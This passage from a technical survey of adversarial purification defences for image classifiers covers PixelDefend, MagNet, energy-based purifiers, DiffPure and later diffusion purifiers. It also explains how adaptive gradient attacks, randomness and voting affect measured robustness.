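| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, $L_2$ | 92% to 99% | 55% |

Against the filters, the attackers chose a wrong label at random for each picture and made the classifier output it every time. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

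Defense-GAN held up best, though only on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that the generator itself could produce, with changes averaging only 1.46 times the size needed to fool the undefended classifier. A perfect search for the generator's closest match to the input would return these images unchanged, and the classifier would get them wrong. The actual search is inaccurate and often returns a different image. The 55% accuracy that remained under attack therefore seems to come from flaws in the search, and a better search might make the defence worse.

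Meng and Chen had never claimed that MagNet would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of it, and their own attack on a known autoencoder reduced accuracy to almost zero. They proposed training eight autoencoders and picking one at random for each input, which gave an accuracy of about 81%. Chance alone would give roughly the same figure, since an attacker who targets one autoencoder guesses right one time in eight and otherwise faces an accuracy of about 92%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke MagNet by training 32 autoencoders of their own and finding perturbations that fooled all of them. These perturbations also fooled the defender's autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet made the attack a little harder, raising the average $L_2$ change on CIFAR-10 from 0.30 to 0.45, which is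 still within the usual budget of 0.5.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- Single-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget doesn't help the attacker, or an unlimited one doesn't bring accuracy to zero.

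In the original Defense-GAN results, a Carlini-Wagner attack with no limit on the size of the change fooled even the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time. An attacker with no limit can turn one digit into another, so the attack must have been failing for some reason other than the classifier's robustness.

### Energy-based purification

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, designed a purifier with these attacks in mind. They trained a network $U$ to give a low number, called an energy, to pictures like those in its training data. Starting from the input, the purifier repeats the step

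$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2} \nabla U(x_k) + \tau z_k,$$

where $\tau$ sets the step size and $z_k$ is fresh random noise. The first change moves the picture towards lower energy, and the noise gradually washes out the perturbation. With enough steps the picture would lose all trace of the input, including its subject, but the subject fades more slowly. The method depends on stopping in between. Up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, and Hill and colleagues settled on 1,500. They also had to change how they trained the network, because energy models usually produce garish, oversaturated pictures after that many steps.

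On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.30% to 84.12%. With perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy was 78.91% when PGD attacked the classifier alone and 54.90% under BPDA combined with EOT. The 54.90% is higher than the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network but lower than the 62.5% of a newer adversarially trained network. It is also only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since it comes from the team's own attack, which used a crude stand-in for the purifier that returns its input unchanged.

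The method requires a great deal of computation. Because some pictures changed label from run to run, Hill and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores over many purified copies, and found that about 150 gave stable answers. At 1,500 steps per copy, labeling one small picture takes 225,000 gradient computations, although the energy network is light.

### Cheap filters in 2025 and 2026

A filter may weaken attacks made without it in mind, but that doesn't show it would stop an attacker who includes the filter when computing the attack. JPEG compression is easy to include. Shin and Song built a smooth approximation of the whole algorithm, and *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of compression as a purifier, reports that they bypassed the defence entirely.

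Researchers still use the old filters as baselines. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) compares its defence with JPEG compression at quality 75 and with reduction to 3-bit colour, the settings that Guo and colleagues used.

The most informative recent test is in *DRIFT* (2026), which attacks robot-control models with an adversarial patch rather than a faint perturbation over the whole picture. At JPEG quality 75 and above, the attack still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on two of the four sets of robot tasks. Quality 50 cut its success rate to 2%. When the attackers included JPEG in their PGD loop, the rate rose to 28.7%, still well below the rate with no defence. This is a real benefit for a filter that needs very little compute, but the 2% result alone badly understates the risk.

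*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated pictures. JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' performance under attack, but with heavier compression the damage to the pictures outweighed the gain.

Newer compressors use neural networks and can fill in realistic detail that compression removed. In *Keep It Real*, the two most realistic ones lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks, while another, Hyperprior, had looked robust mainly because it masked its gradients. *Keep It Real* found no sign that realism hides gradients, so the realistic compressors may actually be harder to attack. But Song and colleagues also had reasons to think PixelDefend was hard to attack, and an attack defeated it within months.

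## Purifying with diffusion models

Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise of every strength from images. The purifier adds noise to the input image and then uses the model to remove it, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's perturbation. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as DiffPure, and most later diffusion purifiers are variations on it.

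### How DiffPure purifies a picture

A diffusion model has a time $t$ that runs from 0, for a clean picture, to 1, where almost nothing but noise remains. A schedule $\beta(t)$ sets how fast the noise comes in. The usual one rises in a straight line from 0.1 at $t = 0$ to 20 at $t = 1$. The schedule determines

$$\alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds},$$

which is the share of the picture's variance that survives until time $t$.

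To train the model, developers take a clean picture $x$, choose a time $t$ at random and mix in noise $\epsilon$, an independent random number for each pixel value with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then adjust a network $\epsilon_\theta$ so that it predicts this noise as well as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\, \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon,\; t\big) \big\|_2^2.$$

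This training involves no adversarial examples and no particular classifier, so the finished model can protect any classifier of similar pictures.

DiffPure handles an input $x_a$, attacked or not, in three steps:

1. Choose a time $t^*$ and add the corresponding amount of noise all at once:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon.$$

2. Starting from $x(t^*)$, run the learned reverse process back to $t = 0$:

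$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[x + 2 s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}.$$

3. Give the resulting picture to the classifier.

In the reverse equation, $dt$ is a tiny step backwards in time and $d\bar{w}$ is fresh random noise. The function $s_\theta$ is called the score. It estimates the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable fastest, and the network's noise prediction supplies it, since $s_\theta(x,t) = -\epsilon_\theta(x,t)/\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}$. A computer approximates the equation with steps of a fixed length $h$:

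$$x(t-h) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,h\,\big[x(t) + 2 s_\theta(x(t),t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;z,$$

where $z$ is a new draw of noise. Each step removes some of the predicted noise, undoes a little of the shrinking from step 1, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Nie and colleagues used $h$ = 0.001, so a purifier with $t^*$ = 0.1 runs the network 100 times.

### Choosing the amount of noise

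For CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues chose $t^*$ = 0.1. With the usual schedule, the integral of $\beta$ up to that time is about 0.11, so $\alpha(t^*)$ is about 0.90. The image keeps about 90% of its variance, and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models scale pixel values to the range -1 to 1, twice as wide as usual, so a change of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.06, and the noise on a typical pixel value is about five times as large as the attacker's change.

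That comparison overstates the noise's effect, because the attacker's small changes add up while random noise mostly cancels out. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full budget, the perturbation's $L_2$ length at $t^*$ = 0.1 is about 3.3. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 in the perturbation's direction, so the perturbation is still about ten times as large.

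| $t^*$ | Variance kept | Standard deviation of the noise | Perturbation relative to noise, per pixel value | Perturbation relative to noise, along its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 0.17 | 0.36 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 79% | 0.46 | 0.12 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1 |

At the usual settings, the noise doesn't completely hide the perturbation. The purifier relies on the network to remove what is left, since natural pictures don't contain it. With too little noise, the network treats most of the fine detail as part of the original picture and preserves it, including the perturbation.

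Too much noise destroys detail that the diffusion model must then fill in, and it may generate the wrong object. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog that the classifier labels "frog" after purification with $t^*$ = 0.1 but "dog" with $t^*$ = 0.06. For another picture, $t^*$ = 0.1 added too little noise to remove the perturbation.

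Nie and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the purified picture $\hat{x}$ can be from the clean picture $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 \;\leq\; \|\delta\|_2 + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $C_1$ depends on the number of pixel values and the required probability, and $C_2$ depends on the largest score the network can return. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, which matches the damage from too much noise. But the bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so it doesn't show that purification removes anything.

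The best $t^*$ therefore has to be found by experiment. As Nie and colleagues raised $t^*$ on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a $t^*$ between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the attack. One attack, BPDA with EOT, replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple stand-in and averages over random draws. Raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy against this attack from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%.

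The position of the peak depends on the strength of the attack. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked DiffPure with 200 steps of PGD through the whole purifier and found that robust accuracy kept rising as they added noise. Because a weaker attack may lead to a different setting, $t^*$ is best tuned under the strongest adaptive attack available.

The right amount of noise also depends on what the classifier has to recognise. On CelebA-HQ, a dataset of large face photographs, Nie and colleagues used $t^*$ = 0.5 against perturbations of up to 16/255. Under BPDA and EOT, a classifier for eyeglasses was right 90.6% of the time, but one for smiles only 59.1%.

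### Why it helps

Nie and colleagues explain DiffPure as returning pictures to their natural distribution. They proved that adding noise to both adversarial examples and clean pictures brings their distributions steadily closer together. Once the two are close enough, the reverse process should turn both into natural pictures. The theorem doesn't establish how close they are at a given $t^*$, and the table above suggests that they can still be far apart at $t^* = 0.1$.

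Consistent with this explanation, purification almost completely removes perturbations made without regard to the purifier. When Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack against a CIFAR-10 classifier alone and then purified the resulting images, accuracy was 89.6%, about the same as on clean images.

Adaptive attacks are harder to explain this way. The reverse process has a deterministic version,

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[x + s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt,$$

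which leads to the same distribution of pictures without adding fresh noise. If purification worked only by returning pictures to that distribution, the two versions should be about equally robust. When Nie and colleagues switched to the deterministic one, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, but accuracy under an adaptive AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that randomness is the main reason DiffPure resists adaptive attacks. They built one purifier that adds noise both at the start and during the reverse process, and another that adds it only at the start. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 that averaged each gradient over 10 random draws, the first had a robust accuracy of 47.3% on CIFAR-10 and the second had 42.2%.

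Liu and colleagues then gave the attacker the random numbers the purifier would use. When the attacker knew only the starting noise, the purifier with noise throughout kept much of its robustness, but the other purifier lost almost all of its robustness. The purifier with noise throughout lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew every random number. If the starting noise had washed out the perturbation, knowing its values shouldn't have helped the attacker so much.

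One proposed explanation is that each draw of noise has its own most damaging direction. An attacker who doesn't know the draw has to follow an average over many draws, which can miss the worst direction for the one the purifier uses. Adversarial training instead makes the loss rise slowly in every direction.

Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers cannot purify adversarial perturbations effectively. That conclusion is too strong for standard attacks, against which Nie and colleagues measured 89.6% accuracy. Purification seems to stop perturbations made without regard to the purifier, while randomness seems to provide most of the remaining protection against perturbations aimed at the purifier.

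Stronger attacks also shrink the benefit of randomness in the reverse process. In the original tests, the random version was 31 points more robust than a deterministic one. With 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per gradient, the gap was about 10 points in Sun and colleagues' tests and about 5 points in Li and colleagues' tests.

The defender therefore has to keep the random numbers secret. Fixing the random seed to make results reproducible may remove most of the purifier's robustness. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If an attacked picture gets past the purifier on one draw in five, an attacker who can submit it ten times has about an 89% chance of getting it through at least once.

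### Guiding the purifier with the input

Wang and colleagues (2022) developed GDMP, a purifier that adds plenty of noise to the input and then, in the reverse process, guides the picture back towards the input as it removes the noise. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), the aim was to avoid a trade-off in choosing $t^*$, since a long diffusion removes the perturbation but makes the picture less similar to the original. GDMP can measure the distance to the input by the mean squared difference between pixel values or by a structural similarity score.

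Guiding purification with the input has a weakness, because the input contains the perturbation. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, using PGD with 20 steps and 10 draws, robust accuracy was 40.8% without guidance, 41.0% with guidance by squared difference and 38.2% with guidance by structural similarity. Guidance raised clean accuracy by less than a point. GDMP did much worse in Sun and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, where PGD at 4/255 with 20 steps and 20 draws reduced its accuracy to 0.4%, compared with 30.3% for DiffPure.

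According to *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), MimicDiffusion tries to avoid this problem by guiding the reverse process to imitate the path the diffusion model would take from a clean input.

### Training the purifier on attacks

An ordinary diffusion model learns to remove random noise, but a purifier also has to remove perturbations. Li and colleagues therefore retrained the model for both tasks. Their method, ADBM, builds what they call a bridge from noisy adversarial examples to clean pictures. During training, the network receives

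$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + \frac{\alpha_T\,(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_T)}\,\delta,$$

where $x$ is the clean picture, $\delta$ is a perturbation, $\alpha_t$ is the share of variance left at step $t$, and $T$ is the step where purification begins. The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary diffusion model. The factor in front of $\delta$ equals $\sqrt{\alpha_T}$ at step $T$, so the network starts with the whole perturbation, just as it would in use. By step 0 the factor has fallen to zero. The network learns to predict the noise plus a scaled copy of the perturbation, so removing its prediction removes both.

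Li and colleagues compute each perturbation with three steps of PGD, searching for changes that fool the classifier even after the diffusion model has cleaned the image. Averaging over random draws would make this very slow, so they hold the noise and the time step fixed during each computation. They retrain only the diffusion model and leave the classifier unchanged. Retraining took 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

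The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a large classifier. They attacked the purifiers with PGD, using 200 steps and 20 draws per gradient, and the adversarially trained network with AutoAttack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_1$, 12 | $L_2$, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against $L_\infty$ attacks | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| GDMP | 93.2% | 22.1% | 28.7% | 35.7% |
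| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The $L_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. ADBM was trained only on $L_\infty$ perturbations, but it also improved on DiffPure under the other two norms. It still scores 23 points lower than the adversarially trained network against the attack that network was trained on. Unlike that network's accuracy, ADBM's doesn't collapse when the attacker switches to a different norm.

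Li and colleagues also proved that ADBM would restore pictures perfectly in one step if its training loss reached zero. The loss can't reach zero in practice, because noise destroys information that no network can recover exactly.

Liu and colleagues developed a similar method, called ADDT. They replace the values of each perturbation with random Gaussian values of the same rank, so the most positive value becomes the largest random value, the next becomes the second largest, and so on. This keeps the pattern of the attack while making the perturbation resemble the random noise that a diffusion model expects.

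ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.9% to 55.8% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws. Retraining a smaller diffusion model on clean images gave no gain, so the improvement seems to come from the attacks used in training. Robustness also improved when the attacker knew all the random numbers, so ADDT does more than make the attacker's gradient less reliable. On ImageNet, ADDT raised robust accuracy only from 35.3% to 35.8% under the same attack at 4/255.

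Both methods need a classifier during training, which makes the purifier less independent of the classifier. The loss of independence seems small, since both research groups found that the retrained purifier also helped classifiers that weren't used to train it.

### Varying the amount of noise

A single value of $t^*$ treats a clean picture and a heavily attacked one alike. Sun and colleagues' method, SSNI, chooses the amount of noise for each picture using the length of its score vector. This length tends to be small for natural pictures and grows with the size of the perturbation. Because it also depends on the noise level at which the network computes it, SSNI averages the score over several low noise levels and then takes the length $r$ of the average. It sets the time to

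$$t(x) = \frac{t^* + b}{1 + e^{-(r-\mu)/\tau}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average value of $r$ over 5,000 clean pictures, $\tau$ controls how sharply the noise increases, and $b$ allows the result to exceed $t^*$. A typical clean picture therefore gets only about half the maximum noise.

Sun and colleagues added SSNI to DiffPure, to GDMP and to a purifier by Lee and Kim (2023), which purifies each picture several times and introduces the noise gradually. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

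| Purifier | Clean accuracy | PGD and EOT | AutoAttack | BPDA and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.7% | 48.0% | 66.7% | 81.9% |
| DiffPure with SSNI | 93.3% | 48.6% | 66.9% | 82.1% |
| GDMP | 92.5% | 36.7% | 64.5% | 79.9% |
| GDMP with SSNI | 94.1% | 41.0% | 66.5% | 81.0% |
| Lee and Kim | 90.1% | 56.1% | 69.9% | 88.4% |
| Lee and Kim with SSNI | 93.6% | 56.5% | 72.3% | 87.3% |

SSNI clearly improves clean accuracy, but its gains under PGD are smaller than the variation between runs for both DiffPure and Lee and Kim's purifier. On ImageNet, it raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 30.3% to 33.7% against a PGD attack that used only 20 steps at 4/255. SSNI also gives attackers a new target, because it adds less noise to an input if the perturbation keeps the score small, so Sun and colleagues included the choice of noise in their attacks.

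In the same table, GDMP looks nearly as good as DiffPure under AutoAttack but is 11 points worse under PGD.

MANI-Pure (2025) varies the noise by frequency, so that the fine patterns in a picture and its broad shapes can get different amounts. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine several noise levels instead. Their purifier doesn't run a reverse process. It changes the picture in a series of small updates, and for each update it makes a heavily noised copy and a lightly noised one. The diffusion model cleans each copy in a single step, giving a coarse version $u_c$ that has lost most of the perturbation and a fine version $u_f$ that has kept more detail. The purifier then moves the picture towards

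$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

If $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, the target is a blend of the two versions. A value above 1 exaggerates the detail that the coarse version lost, which can restore the object but can also bring back part of the perturbation.

Wesego and Rooshenas report better robust accuracy than earlier diffusion purifiers against $L_\infty$ attacks. Their tests used adaptive versions of PGD, BPDA and AutoAttack, and also DiffBreak, which attacks diffusion purifiers by making smooth changes to the image. TARO had more difficulty removing $L_2$ perturbations, and a penalty for disagreement between the two versions helped with these.

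In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) use much more noise than DiffPure, both at the start and during the reverse process. They suspect that the extra noise misleads attackers who rely on gradients from the diffusion model, which fits Liu and colleagues' account of randomness. NADD also corrects the picture during the reverse process to keep its distance from the input between a minimum and a maximum. A result beyond the maximum may show a different object, while one closer than the minimum may still fool the classifier, because an adversarial example has many others near it.

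NADD reached 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255. Nguyen and colleagues call this a record, 2.1 points above the previous best, but Nie and colleagues had already reported 44.4% for DiffPure with a wide classifier under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit. The record can therefore hold only for a particular classifier or a stronger version of the attack.

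### Blur, patches and other kinds of input

Some attackers blur a picture, cover part of it or bend it slightly, for instance with a printed patch or an optical film. The difference between the original and the result can be large at every pixel, so a purifier designed for faint changes may settle on the wrong object. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, handle such attacks by estimating the clean picture and the change together. If $f(x, v)$ is the picture that results from applying a change with settings $v$ to a clean picture $x$, NAPPure looks for the $x$ and $v$ that minimise

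$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(x + \sigma n) - x\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\,\phi(v) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|x_a - f(x,v)\|_2^2.$$

The first term is small when $x$ looks natural, as measured by adding noise $\sigma n$ to $x$ and recovering it with the diffusion model's denoiser $D$. The second term penalises extreme changes, and the third requires that applying the change to $x$ gives back the input $x_a$. For blur, $v$ describes how each pixel spreads into its neighbours. For a patch, it contains the patch's position, size and contents, and for a distortion, how far each pixel has moved. The purifier updates $x$ and $v$ in turn and passes the final $x$ to the classifier.

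On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, NAPPure's robust accuracy averaged 70.8% under blur, patches and distortions chosen to raise the classifier's loss. A standard diffusion purifier averaged 43.2% and adversarial training 33.8%. To use NAPPure, the defender has to know the type of change in advance, though not its settings. A system that faces several types therefore needs either a combined model of them or a reliable way to tell them apart.

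CLIPure (2025) protects CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, by purifying the list of numbers that CLIP computes from a picture, rather than the picture itself. The DiffPure recipe also works for sound, including speech. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* mentions an audio purifier that adds noise to the waveform and removes it with a diffusion model trained on waveforms.

### Seconds per picture

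A purifier's running time depends mainly on how often it runs the diffusion network. Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on a V100, an older data-centre graphics processor, and acknowledged that it was too slow for real-time tasks. Sun and colleagues used the newer A100, and Nguyen and colleagues the still newer H100. Because the processors and programs differ, only times from the same processor are directly comparable.

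| Purifier | Processor | CIFAR-10, seconds per picture | ImageNet, seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | V100 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DiffPure | V100 | 10.56 | 17.14 |
| DiffPure | A100 | 3.93 | 8.98 |
| DiffPure with SSNI | A100 | 4.47 | 14.44 |
| GDMP | A100 | 5.17 | 11.27 |
| Lee and Kim | A100 | 14.90 | 35.09 |
| DiffPure | H100 | not measured | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim, 8 rounds | H100 | not measured | 46.98 |
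| NADD | H100 | not measured | 1.08 |

Sun and colleagues call SSNI lightweight. That is fair for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet SSNI makes DiffPure about 60% slower. NADD is much faster because it uses a newer type of diffusion model that needs only 29 steps.

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, reduced purification to a few steps through distillation, training a fast model to reproduce the result of a slow one. The fast model learns to jump from any point on the reverse path to its end. It works on a compressed version of the picture, and its training uses the same bridge formula as ADBM. To make up for detail lost in the jump, DBLP also gives the model a map of the picture's edges. The map comes from the attacked input, so an attacker can influence it.

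Huang and colleagues give DBLP's running time as about 0.2 seconds per picture in one place and 0.1 seconds in another. A car at 100 km/h travels about 6 metres in 0.2 seconds and 30 metres in the 1.08 seconds that NADD needs. A service that checks a million pictures a day, one at a time, would need 3 processors at 0.2 seconds per picture, 13 at NADD's speed and 123 at the speed DiffPure reached on the V100 with CIFAR-10 pictures.

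Distillation may not be necessary, at least for small pictures. The network's noise prediction gives a direct estimate of the clean picture:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x(t^*) - \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon_\theta(x(t^*),t^*)}{\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}}.$$

Li and colleagues tested DiffPure with this single step on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 92.3%, and robust accuracy was 43.0% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws. With five reverse steps, the figures were 92.5% and 42.2%. Going from five reverse steps to one lowered ADBM's robust accuracy by 2 points. The shortcut works only with the deterministic reverse process. With the random one, cutting 100 steps to 5 reduced clean accuracy from 90.5% to 68.8%.

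DiffPure's running time is proportional to the number of steps, so a single step should take about 0.1 seconds on the V100, which would match DBLP's speed without any retraining.

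## Measuring how robust a purifier is

Published figures for DiffPure's robust accuracy under adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 range from more than 80% to about 10%, though the purifier has hardly changed. Part of the drop comes from attacks using better gradients. The rest comes from how testers score a defence that can classify the same image correctly on one pass and incorrectly on the next.

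### Gradients through a long, random process

An adaptive attacker wants the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the unpurified picture. Computing it requires backpropagating through every step of the purifier, and software normally stores each step's intermediate values until backpropagation has finished. DiffPure runs its network 100 times on a CIFAR-10 picture, so backpropagation needs roughly 100 times the memory of a single run. Nie and colleagues point out that earlier purifier papers avoided this problem with approximate gradients or attacks that need no gradient.

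BPDA, the approximation that takes the least compute, treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. This is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how several purifiers respond to clean images and found that diffusion purifiers make much stronger, structured changes, so BPDA approximates them poorly.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. It treats the gradient as the solution of a second differential equation and solves that equation alongside the first, without storing intermediate states. The result would be exact if the solver made no numerical error, but real solvers make some because they take steps of finite length.

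Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, proposed a surrogate process. The attacker backpropagates through a shortened purifier, with perhaps 10 long steps instead of 100 short ones, then tests the resulting image on the real purifier.

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient by trading memory for time:

1. Run the purifier forwards. Save the picture after each step, along with the random noise, and discard everything else.
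2. Take the last step, load the picture that went into it, and run that step again, this time keeping its intermediate values.
3. Use those values to carry the gradient back across the step, then discard them.
4. Repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the input.

In the notation used for DiffPure, each repetition computes

$$\nabla_{x(t)} L = \left(\frac{\partial x(t-h)}{\partial x(t)}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x(t-h)} L .$$

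The extra cost is about one more forward run, and only one step's intermediate values are in memory at a time.

The purifier's randomness is a separate difficulty. A perturbation that works against one draw of noise may fail against the next, so the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient of that average from $N$ of them:

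$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}\,[L(g(p(x)), c)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(g(p_i(x)), c),$$

where $p_i$ is the purifier with its $i$-th set of random numbers. The random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. In tests by Liu and colleagues with 20 steps of PGD, going from 1 draw per step to 10 cut DiffPure's robust accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96% and GDMP's from 53.13% to 40.97%. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, repeated the estimate many times for one picture and found that it kept getting steadier until about 64 draws. Most papers use 10 or 20.

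### What better gradients did to the figures

DiffPure's original robust accuracy of 70.64% came from AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, and Nie and colleagues reported gains of up to 5.44 points over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim retested DiffPure on 512 images, using 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws per gradient. Its robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients but 46.84% with surrogate gradients. GDMP's robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and that of DISCO, a purifier without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero when the attacker used its real gradients.

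The choice of attack mattered too. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. This is a problem for purifier papers because AutoAttack is usually used to evaluate adversarially trained classifiers. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the gap was only about 2 points.

Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT, with gradients taken directly through the whole defence. If memory doesn't allow that, they prefer the surrogate to the adjoint method. In one of their examples, the adjoint method made a defence called SODEF seem to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%. With directly computed gradients the figure was 49.28%, so SODEF had actually made the classifier less robust.

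More exact gradients have barely changed DiffPure's figure since then. Li and colleagues used checkpointing and got 45.83% with 100 random reverse steps. Kassis and colleagues got 48.05% with only 10 attack steps but 128 draws per step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, got 45.69% with 20 draws. Four groups with different code and slightly different classifiers agree to within about 2 points. Under a good norm-bounded attack, one pass through DiffPure gives the right label a little under half the time.

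Exact gradients lowered the robust accuracy of other purifiers more. In 2020, Hill and colleagues proposed an energy-based purifier that had a robust accuracy of 54.90% under BPDA and EOT. When Du and colleagues attacked a purifier of this type using an exact gradient, its robust accuracy was 7.84%.

### One pass, ten tries or a vote

Suppose an attacked picture gets past the purifier on a share $p$ of passes. If the attacker can submit it $N$ times and needs only one success, the chance of success is

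$$1 - (1-p)^N .$$

A defender can instead purify the picture $N$ times, classify every copy and return the most common label. For the vote to fail, more than half the copies must usually be wrong, which has a chance of

$$\sum_{k > N/2} \binom{N}{k} \, p^k (1-p)^{N-k} .$$

| Failure chance per pass | At least one failure in 10 tries | 6 or more of 10 votes fail | 65 or more of 128 votes fail |
|---|---|---|---|
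| 10% | 65% | 0.015% | practically 0% |
| 30% | 97% | 4.7% | practically 0% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% | about 99% |

If an attack succeeds on 10% of passes, voting makes the weakness negligible. An attacker who submits the picture to ten separate votes succeeds only about 0.15% of the time. If the attack succeeds on 60% of passes, voting fails too, and adding more votes makes a wrong label more likely to win.

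A test with one pass per picture can't distinguish these situations. If ten attacked pictures each fail on 10% of passes, the average single-pass score is 90%. It is also 90% if one of the ten always fails and the other nine never do. If the attacker gets ten tries at each picture, the first score drops to 35% and the second stays at 90%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from GDMP's) proved that an unbiased estimate of the risk over $M$ tries requires at least $M$ passes per picture.

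Whether retries matter depends on the system. A spammer can send the same image to thousands of inboxes, and someone evading a filter for phishing pages or illegal images can keep uploading. A login page may lock the account after ten attempts, but at a 10% success rate per attempt, ten attempts give the attacker about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. A camera filming a printed sign gives the attacker a new attempt with every frame, since each frame gets a fresh draw of noise. Storing the answer for each picture and reusing it would stop exact repeats, but the attacker could change one pixel and try again.

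Voting takes less time than purifying each copy in turn would, because a graphics processor can purify many copies at once. Kassis and colleagues timed DiffPure on CIFAR-10 using an A100. One copy took 5.29 seconds, 10 took 6.54 and 128 took 26.53. On ImageNet-sized images, where fewer copies fit in memory, the time rose from about 7 seconds for one copy to 25 for eight.

### DiffHammer

Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over draws can weaken an attack. Suppose half of the draws fail when a certain pixel gets brighter and the other half fail when it gets darker. The gradients cancel and the attacker makes no progress, even though changing the pixel in either direction would break half the draws.

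The attack looks for the largest group of draws that one perturbation can break. It alternates between estimating the probability that each draw belongs to that group and computing a gradient that weights each draw by that probability. It combines the gradients at the purifier's output and backpropagates them through a single representative draw, which weakens the attack only slightly and avoids a roughly tenfold increase in computing time.

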